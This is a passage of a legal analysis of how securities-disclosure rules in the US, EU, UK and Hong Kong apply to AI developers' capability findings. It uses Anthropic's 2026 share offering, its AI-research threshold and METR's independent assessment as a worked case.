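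Under *In re Alphabet*, the developer should not file that sentence. It effectively repeats the February warning, and investors would conclude from it that no model had reached a threshold. *Macquarie* does not protect the developer, because it has chosen to speak on the subject. Deleting the risk factor would be no better, since the SEC requires an update on material changes and readers might think the danger had passed.

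A safer version would read: "In March, an internal test indicated that an unreleased model had reached the AI research threshold in our safety policy. We have tightened security and may delay the model's release. Other models may reach this or other thresholds." This does not reveal the score, the task or anything about the training method. It also follows the advice in Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* to state that the risk has occurred and may occur again. The article also suggests adding a general notice that describing a risk does not mean it has yet to occur. Such a notice is easy to include, but a court may give it little weight if the company knew of a specific event.

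If staff disagree about what the test shows, the company can say so. The statement "We are assessing whether a recent test result means that a model has reached the threshold" doesn't commit the company to anything more, and it is accurate until the assessment ends.

Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would also have to show that the company misled them knowingly or with extreme recklessness. The developer might reply that the sixty employees who knew of the result never told the finance department. That could defeat a fraud claim, but it would expose a failure in the procedures the SEC requires listed companies to have for getting such information to the people who prepare their reports. In Alphabet's case, the internal memo helped persuade the court that senior executives knew about the problem. The written risk assessment required by the developer's safety policy could likewise help show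 that its executives knew of the result.

### Predictions about future models

Under a safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors can't win a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement, such as a sales forecast or a plan for a future product, if the company identified it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The SEC can still sue. The safe harbor can cover a prediction such as "We expect our next model to do most of our research engineering," but not a statement about the present such as "Our current model cannot do this work."

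The warnings must also be accurate. In a 2015 case about the audio equipment maker Harman, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that cautionary language is not meaningful if it is misleading in light of what has already happened. A developer that keeps warning that its models "may" reach a threshold after one already has could therefore lose protection for its forecasts too.

The safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings. A company selling shares for the first time has no record of past forecasts for investors to check, and it has a strong incentive to be optimistic. Courts can still dismiss claims about predictions that came with specific warnings, under an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution", but the company loses the statute's stronger protection. If OpenAI goes public in 2027 as planned, any forecast in its prospectus about the capabilities of its next models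 will carry Section 11 liability without the safe harbor. Its lawyers will probably want to cut such forecasts, even though investors would want to read them. Forecasts in its later reports could qualify for the safe harbor.

### Claiming too much

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate what an unreleased model can do, and outsiders usually can't check. Strauss and colleagues cite a count in which shareholder class actions over allegedly misleading statements about AI rose from 7 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, with another 12 in 2025 by the time they wrote. Courts tolerate vague optimism, on the theory that investors know to discount it, but are less forgiving of concrete claims about what a system already does.

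In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had been listed on Nasdaq. Presto had claimed that its AI voice system eliminated the need for staff to take drive-through orders, when the great majority of orders still required human help. It had also failed to disclose that the technology in its earlier units belonged to another company. Presto agreed to an order to stop violating the law, without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no fine, partly because of its financial condition. Presto's system was already in restaurants, but a false claim about a model still in testing would break the same rules.

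Tesla did better against shareholders who sued in 2023 over statements by the company and Elon Musk about the safety of its driver-assistance software and how soon its cars would drive themselves. In September 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit but let the shareholders amend their complaint. She treated many of the statements as protected predictions, and found that the shareholders had not adequately shown that the others were false or that Musk knew they were.

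Many of Tesla's statements were about what its cars would do later, whereas Presto described what its system was supposedly already doing. The same difference matters for an AI developer. If its model has attempted the research task once and succeeded, saying that the model "can do a specialist team's work in a week" is a claim about the present with very little evidence to support it. "We hope that our models will soon do this work reliably" is much safer, provided that the company does hope so and has no results suggesting that they won't.

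### Proposals for AI-specific disclosure

Under these general rules, a listed developer that has said nothing misleading can often keep a material capability finding to itself until its next periodic report, and sometimes for longer. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to ask companies about AI directly. They collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings by 1,741 companies and found that the companies mostly reported AI's effects under the catch-all Item 8.01, which the researchers take as a sign of confusion about where such events belong. The largest technology companies made few of these filings. In almost three years, Amazon made 14, Meta 12, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9.

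The positive tone of most filings is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks, because companies use Form 8-K to announce deals and results whatever the subject. A comparison with filings unrelated to AI would have helped. The small number of filings from the largest companies is more informative, because it suggests that a new 8-K item would add little about frontier models unless its trigger were quite broad.

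The proposed remedy is modeled on the SEC's cybersecurity rules. Companies would report AI incidents on Form 8-K and describe each year how they use AI, who oversees it and which outside suppliers they depend on. The SEC would issue guidance first, as it did for cybersecurity in 2011. Companies would have to report an incident only if it affected the business, so the March result alone would not require a report, though a major delay to the launch might. Strauss and colleagues also want to make it harder for large companies to stay private. A company must start reporting once it has a certain number of shareholders, which Congress raised from 500 to 2,000 in 2012, with a lower limit for less wealthy investors. Congress also stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay.

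The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a more modest recommendation on December 4, 2025, described in Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Companies would define what they mean by AI, explain how the board oversees it, if at all, and report any material effects that using it has on their operations and products. The committee cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies regard AI as a material risk, but only 40% provide AI-related disclosures and 15% disclose anything about board oversight. The committee was mainly concerned with companies that use AI, but its recommendation would also cover some unreleased models, because a developer whose engineers already rely on one is using it internally.

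The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, urged the agency to "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements for every 'new thing'". Commissioner Hester Peirce asked whether the SEC needed to "force conformity" when companies adopt AI in different ways. Crowell & Moring thought the SEC was unlikely to act on the recommendation. Atkins has a point, because the existing rules already cover AI wherever it is material, and a detailed list of AI disclosures would quickly become outdated. His objection is weaker against a requirement to report particular events promptly, because the general rules leave the timing open.

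In 2026 the SEC has been trying to reduce disclosure. In January it announced plans to narrow Regulation S-K's requirements toward material information, according to Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026). In February SEC Chairman Paul Atkins called for the "minimum effective dose" of regulation, as JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reported. On May 5 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates Capital Markets Edition* (2026) covers that proposal and others that would simplify share offerings and ease reporting requirements for many companies. By September the comment periods had closed and the SEC was widely expected to adopt the rules soon, despite considerable opposition to six-monthly reporting, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed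 Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026). Anyone advising a developer should check whether the SEC has adopted them.

Six-monthly reporting could matter more for capability findings than any of the AI proposals. The developer in the example has to revisit its risk factors in May. If it reported twice a year, it might not do so until August, two months after the model's planned release. It would also have fewer occasions to tell investors that nothing had changed, a statement that could make its silence a half-truth. Strauss and colleagues argue that if quarterly reporting ends, companies should have to report more events as they happen.

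## A worked case: Anthropic's share offering and its AI research threshold

Anthropic faced a version of the "may" problem in the fall of 2026, during its initial public offering. Its prospectus discussed a capability threshold for AI research from its safety policy. Anthropic rewrote that passage twice within fifteen days, and in the last version it told investors that it had met the threshold. In the same few weeks, it published a safety assessment of a new model, and an outside evaluator reported on what it had found inside the company.

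### The threshold

The threshold comes from Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also meet it through "dramatic acceleration", the test that mattered in the offering. This requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Finally, it must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research rather than extra staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

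Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company ordinarily triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Two years of progress in one would therefore be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

This is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' productivity. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81, which means three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026) uses similar reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She estimates that researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast, because they also need computing power for experiments, and perhaps ten times as fast once they have used up the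 easy ideas. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup from the best internal model at about 12 times in informal polls in October. An investor who heard that figure could easily overestimate how fast the models themselves were improving.

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems. It also plans to publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. Investors who learn that Anthropic has met the threshold therefore learn something about its costs, but more about how quickly its next models will arrive.

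### The August risk report

Anthropic had already published one risk report, in February. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other criticisms, it said Anthropic's argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

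Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, lists an updated threshold for AI research among the changes since February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that it also revealed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Ordinary investors could read about this unreleased model in the safety report but could not yet read the prospectus, the document meant for them, because it was still confidential.

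Anthropic told the public that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration in AI research "by less than a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in it was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

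In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15, the date the report covered, were low. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. This was not METR's best guess, because most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed it (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

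Based on the 1.97 figure, the public wording, "less than a factor of 2", was accurate. But it could equally describe a factor of 1.2, and an investor or regulator would most want to know how close the company was to its threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would also have revealed nothing further about Anthropic's methods.

### The filings of October 26 and November 2

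Anthropic devoted 90 pages of its first public filing to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). One of the risks was that the company might not recognize a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened.

In the amended version of November 2, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also wrote that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterward. Anthropic thereby changed a warning about what might happen into a statement that it had happened, much as the hypothetical developer did when it revised its risk factor in May. "Imminently" is an unusual word for a risk factor. Companies tend to write that something "may" or "could" occur, from which investors learn almost nothing about timing. In the same version, Anthropic stated that it had not designated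 any current model as exceeding the threshold.

### METR's assessment of November 5

Three days later METR published its review of the August report and a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its AI for free for the work.

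The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

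METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

The published numbers do not show whether Anthropic had met its threshold. The interval includes values above and below 2, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Since the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, a slow baseline would make 1.9 too high. Cotra nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing for herself, and had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted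 version.

Some of this was already public in Anthropic's safety publications. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with that model, had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. A system card for a Haiku model estimated it at about 1.7. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. The increase was modest, but the unreleased models' scores made it much harder to argue, as one could from the released models alone, that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace.

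### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from METR's reports, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The redacted material included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees the safety policy, conceded that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's work. But according to Brinsa, he defended the redactions as protecting commercially valuable details that rivals could use to speed up their own research.

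METR did not endorse this reasoning. It wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", and warned that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the METR team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

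Anthropic's reason is convincing for the estimates of algorithmic progress, since a rival could use them to decide which lines of research to copy. It is less convincing for a forecast of a future model's scores, from which a rival could learn how fast it needs to improve but not how to do it. Forecasts are also the information investors need most, and they became more important five days later.

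### The system card and the final wording

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, is dated November 9. Anthropic wrote in it that it did not think the model had met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's whole research staff.

The next day Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Zinner, the company now told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It deleted the sentence saying it had not designated any current model. It also wrote that it was still assessing the data and working out the implications, and that much of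 its evidence came from lagging indicators. A benchmark trend shows acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place.

Both statements can be true. The system card covered what one finished model could do, while the amendment covered the company's pace across several models, including some that did not yet exist. Because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, Anthropic can meet the threshold before there is evidence of it from any model. A newspaper that printed only one of the statements would still have misled its readers.

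Expectations are a sensible trigger for safety measures because waiting for proof could mean acting too late, though they are harder for outsiders to check. METR could at least examine past acceleration in Anthropic's data, but the determination depends on forecasts, which were among the material Anthropic had redacted. In the amendment, Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

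### What a company may publish during an offering

Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 limits what a company may say while it is going public. Before it files a registration statement, it may not offer its shares to the general public. A confidential draft does not count as filed, so this ban applied to Anthropic until October 26. After filing, a company may make offers orally, but a written offer has to be a prospectus that meets the SEC's requirements. No sale can take place until the registration statement takes effect. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that stirs up interest in a company without mentioning its shares. A breach can delay the offering and entitle buyers to their money back.

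Rule 169 protects factual information that a private company releases about its business or products in the meantime, if the company has regularly released that kind of information before, in much the same way, and means it for customers, suppliers and others who are not reading as investors. The information must not mention the offering, and the rule does not protect forecasts.

Rule 433 lets a company use written offering material other than the formal prospectus. A company going public generally has to provide the preliminary prospectus, including a price range, with the material or link to it. It also has to add a standard notice and usually file the material with the SEC. Anthropic had left the price range blank on October 26 but had filled in $70 to $78 by November 10. The rule can also cover press interviews that amount to offers. During Google's 2004 offering, before the rule existed,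 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders, and Google added the whole interview to its prospectus.

Most safety publications probably fall outside these restrictions. A system card describes a product, developers routinely publish one with a new model, and its main readers are customers and researchers. Anthropic had also published a risk report in February, months before it submitted its draft prospectus, so the August report continued an existing practice. An evaluator's report is even less like a sales document when the evaluator takes no payment, controls its own conclusions and criticizes the company, as METR did.

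A blog post announcing that a company expects its next models to double its rate of progress would be riskier. Rule 169 would not protect the post, because it is a forecast. Falling outside the rule does not make the post an offer, and companies don't usually sell shares by warning of catastrophic risk. But the warning is also very good news for a company whose business plan depends on AI improving AI, so a cautious lawyer would worry that the SEC might read it as an offer. The prospectus is the safest place for such a statement, and the statement must appear there if it is material and the existing risk factor would mislead investors without it.

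### Filings as a source of capability news

The prospectus worked well for disclosing the bare fact that Anthropic had met its threshold. Every investor could read the news at the same time, eight days before Anthropic priced its shares. Anyone can compare the three dated versions, and the company is liable for what it wrote. The safety reports were slower, since Anthropic publishes one only every three to six months. But the news in the prospectus was easy to miss, because a reader had to notice a changed paragraph in a very long document. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

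The offering gave Anthropic a strong reason to revise its risk factors within days, because a company has to keep its registration statement accurate until the statement takes effect. Now that Anthropic is listed, it will normally update its risk factors in its quarterly reports. If OpenAI had made the same determination that week, it would have had no public filing to amend.

Investors also learned the conclusion but little of the evidence for it. They could get some of that evidence from METR and the system cards, but the forecasts remained secret. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report and whatever else Anthropic knows. That might inform legislators, but shareholders would benefit only if Congress published what it received.

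The case also cannot show how much investors cared about the determination. The final price was above the range in the November 10 amendment, but the shares had no earlier market price for comparison, and demand could have been strong for many other reasons. By November 10 investors had already read "may imminently meet" and METR's estimate, so the determination probably surprised them less than it would have in June.

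The filings don't explain why the wording changed. Anthropic may have received new forecasts, reconsidered its policy after METR's report, or responded to questions from SEC staff. The date of the change, November 10, may simply reflect the offering's timetable. It was the fifteenth day after the first public filing, and a company that began with a confidential draft must file publicly at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The SEC usually publishes its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends, so any letters about the risk factor could appear from mid-December 2026.

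## Rules that require prompt disclosure in the EU, the UK and Hong Kong

A company listed in the EU, the UK or Hong Kong must publish price-sensitive information promptly unless an exception applies, so it can break the law by staying silent. US law often lets a listed company wait until its next periodic report.

None of the developers introduced so far has its main listing in the EU or the UK. The duty to disclose promptly can still apply there to a foreign company that lists only bonds, because it covers any company that has asked for its securities to trade on those markets. Hong Kong's rules already apply to Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent.

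### What a company must publish, and how soon

The EU's rules are in *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation. Article 7 defines inside information as precise, non-public information that relates to a company or its securities and would be likely to have a significant effect on the price of those securities if made public. It can concern a future event if the event can reasonably be expected and the information is specific enough to suggest an effect on the price. A price effect is significant if a reasonable investor would probably take the information into account, which is close to the American test of materiality. Article 17 requires a company to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible". HSF Kramer's *Amendments to EU MAR* notes that the UK kept its own version of the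 regulation, with the same basic duty, after leaving the EU.

Hong Kong's equivalent is Part XIVA of the Securities and Futures Ordinance, in force since January 2013. It covers specific information about the company, its shareholders or officers, or its securities, if the information is not generally known to people who usually trade the shares and is likely to materially affect the price. The company has to publish it "as soon as reasonably practicable" after learning of it.

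The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), Hong Kong's markets regulator, explains these terms in its *Guidelines on Disclosure of Inside Information* (2012). "Likely" means more likely than not. Information about a deal still under negotiation can be specific, but a vague hope can't. The development of a new technology, one of the SFC's examples of an internal matter, is not normally inside information while managers are discussing hypotheses, but it may become so once it is definite. A guess that next year's model might automate research is probably still a hypothesis, while a completed test is much harder to describe as one.

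Under Hong Kong's disclosure rules, a company is treated as knowing something once one of its officers knows it or ought to know it from doing their job. Officers include managers responsible for a substantial part of the business, whatever their titles, so a developer's head of research may well be one. Keeping a result among the engineers is therefore unlikely to delay the duty to disclose, and officers can be personally liable if the company lacks proper procedures for passing such information upward.

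### Conditions for delay in the EU and the UK

Under the UK version of Article 17, a company may delay disclosure if immediate disclosure is likely to harm its legitimate interests, the delay is not likely to mislead the public, and the company can keep the information confidential. The EU used the same conditions until June 5, 2026, when amendments in the Listing Act, a 2024 law meant to make stock market listings more attractive, took effect. The amendments replaced the condition about misleading the public with a narrower one, that the information must not contrast with the company's latest public announcement or other communication on the same matter. The company must tell the regulator about the delay once it has published the information.

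AI developers may still find the new condition hard to meet. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which advised on the details, proposed a list of relevant communications that includes social media posts, interviews and investor roadshows. If a developer's chief executive has told a reporter that its models are years away from doing AI research, the developer probably can't use the delay procedure for the March result. The UK condition is broader because a company's silence can also mislead investors about things it has never discussed.

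Neither version mentions trade secrets, but protecting one can be a legitimate interest. ESMA's 2016 guidelines on delayed disclosure gave the example of an invention whose disclosure would jeopardize the company's intellectual property rights. This example fits a training method better than a test score. ESMA has since consulted on revising the guidelines, according to Mondaq's *ESMA consults on revised MAR guidelines for delayed disclosure of inside information*.

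### Whether a test program is a protracted process

The Listing Act also changed the rules for events that develop in stages, which EU law calls protracted processes. In *Geltl v Daimler*, a 2012 case about the departure of the carmaker's chief executive, the EU's Court of Justice held that an intermediate step could itself be inside information. *Protracted Processes and the Timing of Disclosure After the Listing Act* (Annunziata, 2026) recounts that companies responded by routinely invoking the delay procedure. Now a company has to publish only the final event, because EU legislators reasoned that preliminary information could mislead investors. The company must keep the earlier steps confidential, and the ban on insider trading applies to them from the start.

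The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/789* (2026), in force since July 19, describes a protracted process as a series of actions, steps or decisions, spread over time and directed at an intended result, that the company has to perform at least in part. A training run and a planned series of tests both fit this description.

It is harder to say which event is final. The European Commission's list of 35 examples does not mention AI models. For anything not on the list, a company may reason from similar entries but must be able to justify its choice if the regulator asks. The closest entry is for clinical trials of drugs, where disclosure is due as soon as possible after the trials end. ESMA treated trials as a separate process from the application to sell the drug, because they are long and structured and their outcome can itself be inside information. By that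 analogy, the developer in the running example would have to publish when the outside evaluators finish in the spring and could not wait for the launch in June.

A developer might prefer to compare its tests to a corporate reorganization, where the final event is the governing body's decision to proceed. The trigger for disclosure would then be the decision to launch. This comparison seems weaker where the test result would move the share price whether or not the company launched that model. The clinical analogy also has a problem, because a drug trial's protocol fixes when it ends, whereas a developer can always run one more test. One respondent to ESMA's consultation feared that drug companies with bad results would delay disclosure by calling for further analysis, but ESMA kept the entry. A developer with a written test plan and an end date could defend its timing much more easily.

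Some findings may not belong to any process. If routine tests of a coding model reveal a dangerous ability in biology, a regulator might call the discovery a one-off event because the tests were not intended to produce it. A company must disclose a one-off event as soon as it becomes aware of it. Annunziata reads "process" broadly, to include any process in which the company performs at least some of the steps, which would favor the developer. But ESMA treats profit warnings as one-off events even when they come from internal analysis, and a discovery that the next model is much weaker than the company has told investors looks rather like a profit warning.

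The condition about contrasting announcements applies only when a company uses the delay procedure, which it doesn't need for intermediate steps. A developer in the middle of a test program could therefore apparently stay silent about a result that contradicts its last announcement. But repeating that announcement could violate the regulation's separate ban on spreading information that the company knows to be misleading.

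The EU change does not alter UK law. Unless the UK has amended its own rules, a developer listed in London must consider whether each important result is inside information and, if so, publish it or meet the conditions for delay.

### Hong Kong's safe harbors

Part XIVA lets a company withhold information if disclosure would break a Hong Kong statute or court order. A confidentiality clause in a contract is not enough. Otherwise the company must take reasonable precautions to keep the information confidential, the information must actually remain confidential, and it must fall into at least one of four categories:

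- an incomplete proposal or negotiation
- a trade secret
- emergency funding from Hong Kong's Exchange Fund or a central bank
- information covered by an SFC waiver, which is available when disclosure would conflict with foreign law or an order from a foreign court or authority

For the trade secret category, the SFC looks for confidential information that the company owns and uses in its business, that only a limited number of people know, and that would cause real or significant harm if a competitor had it. Its examples are inventions, manufacturing processes and customer lists. A company with a new drug may stay silent until it has registered the patent. The SFC does not accept the terms of a contract or the company's financial information as trade secrets.

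The training method behind a strong result easily fits this description. The score itself is less certain to fit, because the developer would have to explain how a competitor could use it to cause real harm. This would be hardest to explain for a bare statement that the model is better than its rivals.

The SFC's treatment of companies in financial trouble suggests which parts of such a finding a developer could withhold and which it would have to disclose. A company negotiating a rescue may keep the negotiations secret, but it must disclose the financial deterioration that made them necessary. Similarly, a developer might be able to withhold its method but still have to announce a large change in its expected earnings. Decided cases offer little guidance. By April 2020 the SFC had brought late-disclosure proceedings against eight companies, and the tribunal had found against six, according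 to Conventus Law (2020). Only one of the six cases concerned an incomplete proposal or negotiation.

### A worked example: a result on Monday and a leak on Wednesday

On Monday morning, the head of research at a developer listed only in Hong Kong learns that an unreleased model has beaten every publicly available rival on a broad set of tests. The launch is six weeks away. The developer makes little besides AI models, and its shares have jumped at earlier launches, so the result, if correct, is probably inside information.

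Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) accepts that a company may need to establish the details, verify the facts, assess the impact and take advice before it announces anything, provided that it starts immediately. For an unreleased AI capability, verifying the facts means repeating the tests and checking that the questions were not in the training data, which might take a day or two.

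On Monday the company should also write down the result, when each officer learned of it, and why it does or does not appear to be inside information. If the company wants to delay disclosure after the checks are finished, it needs a safe harbor. The SFC advises companies to consider recording their reasons for relying on one and their steps to preserve confidentiality. The record should describe the harm from disclosure in concrete terms and list everyone with access. Outside evaluators can have access if they need the information for their work and owe the company a duty of confidentiality. The company should have a draft announcement ready.

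By Tuesday evening the second round of tests has confirmed the result. The company decides that the score and the method are trade secrets. Its claim about the score is open to challenge, but if it is right, the company may wait until the launch to disclose, as long as nothing leaks.

On Wednesday at 11 a.m., a technology website publishes the model's internal name and its approximate scores, and the shares rise 9%. The safe harbor for the scores ends at once, even if the company did nothing wrong. The company avoids a breach if it had reasonable measures to monitor confidentiality and now publishes as soon as reasonably practicable. It can't argue that the website has already informed the market, because the SFC considers even accurate and widespread press reports unlikely to make information generally known.

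The company must publish the announcement through the stock exchange's electronic system, and the SFC expects it to do so before briefing the press. The announcement must be balanced, so it should mention any tests on which the model did badly and any safety work that could delay the launch. If the company can't finish a full announcement quickly, it should publish a short holding announcement that gives as much detail as possible and explains why the rest must wait. If it can't do that either, it should consider asking the exchange to suspend trading. The training method did not leak, so the company can presumably still withhold it.

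A vaguer article, claiming only that the company "has something big coming", might not require a response. The company would have to judge from the article's detail and the share price whether somebody had leaked the result. The EU applies a similar test. A company there loses the right to delay disclosure if a rumor is accurate enough to show that the information is no longer confidential.

### How Zhipu announced a new model

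On June 15, 2026, Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, told the exchange that it had launched a new flagship model. In the filing, *Launch of GLM-5.2* (2026), the company stated that the model can process up to a million tokens (units of text roughly the size of a short word) at once, and predicted more use of its paid services. The filing contains no test scores. Zhipu labeled it a "voluntary announcement" and stated that it knew of no inside information that it needed to disclose.

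Investors evidently thought the launch was important. The shares rose by as much as 47.7% in one session, while the Hang Seng Tech Index was up 1.2%, according to Stockopedia's *Zhipu AI Hong Kong stock hits 2-week peak on new model launch*. Yicai Global (2026) reported that the shares had also gained 12% on the morning of the previous model's release in April.

The size of the reaction suggests that Zhipu's staff had price-sensitive information before the launch, but it does not prove that Zhipu broke the rules. The SFC warns that a price movement after an announcement is not conclusive, and once the model was public there may have been nothing left to disclose. The filing also does not show when staff knew how good the model was, or whether the company relied on a safe harbor in the meantime. The heading is questionable too, because the SFC's guidance *Disclosure of Inside Information*,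 last updated in 2014, tells companies not to use "voluntary announcement", which can obscure the importance of the contents.

Alibaba's shares trade in both Hong Kong and New York, so it has to coordinate its announcements in the two markets. The SFC expects companies with more than one listing to release inside information in all their markets at the same time. If Hong Kong's rules required Alibaba to disclose a finding, American investors would therefore receive it too, even if US law allowed the company to wait.

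### Whether a trade secret exception resolves the conflict

An express exception to prompt disclosure largely works for a training method, which investors seldom need to know and the company can withhold for years if it stays secret. But developers usually plan to advertise a benchmark score at launch, so the exception only delays its disclosure, and shareholders who sell during the delay may get too low a price. The company also can't be sure of choosing the date, since a leak by one careless employee can force an announcement within hours.

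The exception avoids disputes over whether commercial secrecy justifies delaying disclosure. But it creates disputes over what counts as a trade secret, and gives companies a reason to apply that label broadly.

Since June, EU rules may in practice have let companies withhold more than Hong Kong's do, even though the EU has no exception for trade secrets. During a protracted process, an EU-listed developer does not have to show that a result is a trade secret or that publishing it would do any harm. A developer with disappointing early scores, which would be of little use to a competitor, could probably wait until testing ended if it were listed in Frankfurt, but might have to publish the scores if it were listed in Hong Kong.

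## Telling some people first, and stopping them from trading

A developer listed in the US can often keep the March result from investors until its May report, but it usually has to tell some other people sooner. Outside evaluators need access to the model, the cloud company wants to know how many servers to reserve, and sixty employees already know. Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, restricts whom a company may tell before it tells the public, and insider trading law limits what those people may then buy and sell.

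### Which companies and speakers Regulation FD covers

The rule applies to companies that have securities registered under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 or must file regular reports with the SEC. That includes every US developer with listed shares, and has included Anthropic since November. OpenAI, which is still private, can show an unreleased model to one prospective investor and not another, provided it misleads neither. However, Free Writings' *What's the Deal?*, a lawyers' guide to the rule, notes that a private company can become subject to it through a registered debt offering. Foreign private issuers, a category that includes many foreign companies with US listings, are exempt.

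Most communications in a registered share offering are also exempt, so Anthropic's executives could answer one fund manager's questions during the offering without publishing the answers. The rule would cover the same conversation today, as well as a briefing for investors in a later private sale of shares.

A statement counts as the company's if it comes from a director, an executive officer, an investor relations or public relations officer, or anyone else who regularly talks to shareholders or market professionals. A head of research probably counts as an executive officer at a company whose main activity is research. A test engineer normally does not, but a senior official who tells the engineer to pass on a test result is responsible for the disclosure.

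Someone who reveals information in breach of a duty to the company is not speaking for it. SEC staff apply this even to senior officials whom company policy does not authorize to talk to investors, according to answers reprinted in Johnson and Sakowitz's *Regulation FD (Selective Disclosure) Guide* (2024). Whether the company has broken Regulation FD can therefore depend on its written list of authorized speakers, although an executive who spoke without authorization may still face an insider trading case.

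### Which recipients trigger it

Regulation FD applies only when the information goes to certain people outside the company: brokers and dealers, investment advisers and institutional managers, investment funds, people associated with any of these firms, and shareholders who can be expected to trade on what they hear. The condition about trading applies only to shareholders, so a hedge fund is covered even if it owns no shares in the developer and has no plans to buy any.

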